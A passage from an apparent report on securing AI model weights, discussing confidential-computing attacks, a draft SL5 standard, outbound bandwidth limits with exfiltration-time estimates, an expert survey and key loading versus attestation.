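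Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a mitigation. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, so by the vendors' definition the hardware has not failed. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the servers. Intel and AMD have a point that customers shouldn't rely on a guarantee the companies never gave. But a company worried about insiders can't leave physical access out of its own threat model, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors among the possible attackers.

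Both TEE.fail and DDRop require control of the server's software as well as physical access to the rack. If a company gives these two kinds of access to different people, a thief needs an accomplice, just as when key custodians and storage administrators are separate. This separation is hard to maintain in a server room because hardware fails often. If each of 1,250 hosts needed one repair a year, the company would have to supervise 1,250 visits, compared with the 16 key loads in the earlier example. The person supervising each visit would also have to know what belongs inside a server.

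*Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* both describe how someone who controls the host's software can get at protected data on AMD processors without visiting the machine. AMD gave the SKYFALL flaw an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so it does treat some breaches as product defects. A company using this hardware needs to install fixes quickly and should expect that its cluster administrators will sometimes be able to read the weights.

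In *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, Amir (2026) reports that AMD is building in protection against physical attack. Even if this reaches server processors, adoption would be slow because companies can't add it to the ones they already own.

### Enclaves, signed code and tamper protection

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues try to cover these gaps together. They would allow only signed code in the weight enclaves and ban interactive coding there, so nobody could type a command and see the result. Staff would have to test every program before signing it, and the accelerators themselves would check the signature.

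Signing individual programs is not enough, because operations that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. For example, if one approved operation rearranges data in memory and another writes results to an output file, a thief who could choose their order might be able to write out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say current systems have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest that the accelerator could accept only an approved sequence of operations, or that companies could combine operations into larger units and verify each unit as a whole. They leave open whether either method would work for training or for research on a model's internals.

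Such research would suffer most from the ban on interactive coding. A researcher might now try 20 small changes to an experiment in a day. If testing and signing each change took an hour, the same work would take 20 hours. The draft permits faster experiments outside the enclaves on less sensitive models, which may be enough for many projects. For the others, managers would face constant requests for exceptions, and every exception would give someone flexible access to the weights again.

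Thiergart and colleagues ask for much more protection against physical attacks than vendors now offer. Tamper protection would have to cover the accelerator's processing cores and memory, wherever data is readable, not just the small component that stores keys. The chip might erase its sensitive data when it detects an intrusion, much as a military loader zeroizes its keys. The draft also requires accelerators to control access to their own memory, which should prevent attacks like TEE.fail, where a compromised Intel or AMD processor undermined the accelerator's security.

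Companies cannot buy any of this today. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

### What a limit on outbound data protects

The last of these controls should work even if the others fail. Hardware at the edge of the enclave would physically limit how fast data can leave. An administrator couldn't raise the limit by changing a setting, and the limit would hold even if nobody noticed the theft. The time needed to send *S* bytes over a link that carries *B* bits per second is:

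*t* = 8*S*/*B*

The table applies this to a limit of 1 Mbit/s, which is about 1,100 times looser than RAND's suggestion of 400 KB an hour.

| What a thief sends | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 TB | 93 days |
| The same weights at four bits each | 500 GB | 46 days |
| 2,000 pages of documents | 6 MB | 48 seconds |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 0.26 milliseconds |

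The theft would take 93 days if the thief could use the whole link. Someone who hid it in a tenth of the normal traffic would need about two and a half years, by which time the model would have lost much of its value. But if a company runs the same model in five enclaves, a thief who could use all five links at full capacity and take a different fifth of the weights from each would finish in under 19 days. The company should therefore set one limit for all its copies combined.

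Thiergart and colleagues have not proposed a figure for the bandwidth limit, and the right one depends on how much useful output has to leave the enclave. At about four bytes of text per token, 1 Mbit/s carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, which could be plenty for a research group. But a public service sending 50 tokens a second to each of a million people would need 1.6 Gbit/s, and at that speed a terabyte could leave in 83 minutes. The limit therefore suits a model used inside a company much better than one sold to the public. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this by requiring other controls if the outputs are not much smaller than the model. They also suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's working notes before its answers leave the enclave.

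A loader doesn't protect weights once they are decrypted, but a bandwidth limit does. The limit can't keep a custodian from stealing the key, but if the encrypted files exist only inside the enclave, the thief still has to get a terabyte past the limit. The limit doesn't apply to the encrypted drives that the draft allows for large transfers between buildings. Someone who steals one of those drives has the whole file and needs only the key to decrypt it, so the weights on the drive are safe only if the loader has protected the key.

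Neither control stops a person who copies readable weights onto a drive and walks out with it. The company would have to rely on escorts, searches and the two-person rule in the server room, the kind of routine measures the NSA struggled to maintain after Snowden.

### How experts ranked confidential computing

Gekker and colleagues asked experts which projects would do most for AI security, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance out of 68, with an average of 42.73. The researchers began with five interviews and a list of 60 ideas. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society added to the list at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would need, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work.

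In that average, a rating of 5 counts as 100 points, a 4 as 10, and a 3 as 1. If 11 people rated the project, for example, four 5s and seven 4s would produce an average of 42.73. Changing one 4 to a 5 would then have moved confidential computing to first place, and changing one 5 to a 4 would have moved it to tenth, so the exact rank means little. The agreement among the experts is more informative, because their ratings of confidential computing varied less than those of any other project for which the paper gives figures.

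Confidential computing also had the lowest cost-effectiveness score in the same list, 0.02. Gekker and colleagues calculated it as:

Cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A low score can therefore mean that a project is hard, that many people are already working on it, or both. It is weak evidence about whether an AI company should use confidential computing. It suggests that a new research group might achieve more with another project, such as developing security audits for AI companies, which scored 1.74. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for a company that sells such audits, and acknowledge that small panels and recruitment through professional networks may have skewed the results.

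A secure weight module ranked eighth in importance. This proposed device would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them inside a tamper-resistant case, as an HSM does with keys. Administrators and technicians could send it questions and receive answers but couldn't read the weights. Gekker and colleagues think the device is probably several years from production, and note that a rival could still train a copy of the model on the device's answers.

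### Does good protection during use make a loader redundant?

A company with all these protections has little use for a loader to deliver its data keys, since it would have to automate their delivery anyway. If an accelerator proves what software it is running before it receives a data key, and then hides both the key and the weights from everyone, having custodians carry a portable device adds little except expense and another object to steal.

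Attestation itself depends on keys that someone had to install. Thiergart and colleagues describe how an accelerator proves its identity with a key embedded during manufacturing. In Naskar's design, the manufacturer generates or injects a separate key pair for each chip and fuses the private key into the silicon. Anyone who copied such keys at the factory might be able to make an ordinary computer look like a genuine accelerator. Gekker and colleagues note that in systems of this kind, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default.

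This reply correctly shows that someone has to load keys carefully, but that person works for the chip manufacturer, and an AI company's own loader has no effect on the factory. The loader helps only if the company adds a key of its own, such as a host key that custodians could load when technicians install each machine. If the key service encrypted the data key under that host key, a forged identity would not be enough to obtain the data key in readable form.

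A host key would also help with a weakness that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found in attested connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), attestation checks a server's software, not its location, so an attacker can divert a connection. The sender verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A malicious server without the right host key couldn't read the data key it received.

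A second key helps less against an insider who can open the host. If the company's key and the manufacturer's key are in the same chip, one successful physical attack might reveal both. The second key would add much only if the two were in separate hardware.

The sceptic also assumes that protection during use is already good, which the attacks of 2025 and 2026 contradict. Even a secure weight module would have to receive the weights from outside, presumably encrypted. Gekker and colleagues advise its designers to decide early who will generate, hold and replace its keys.
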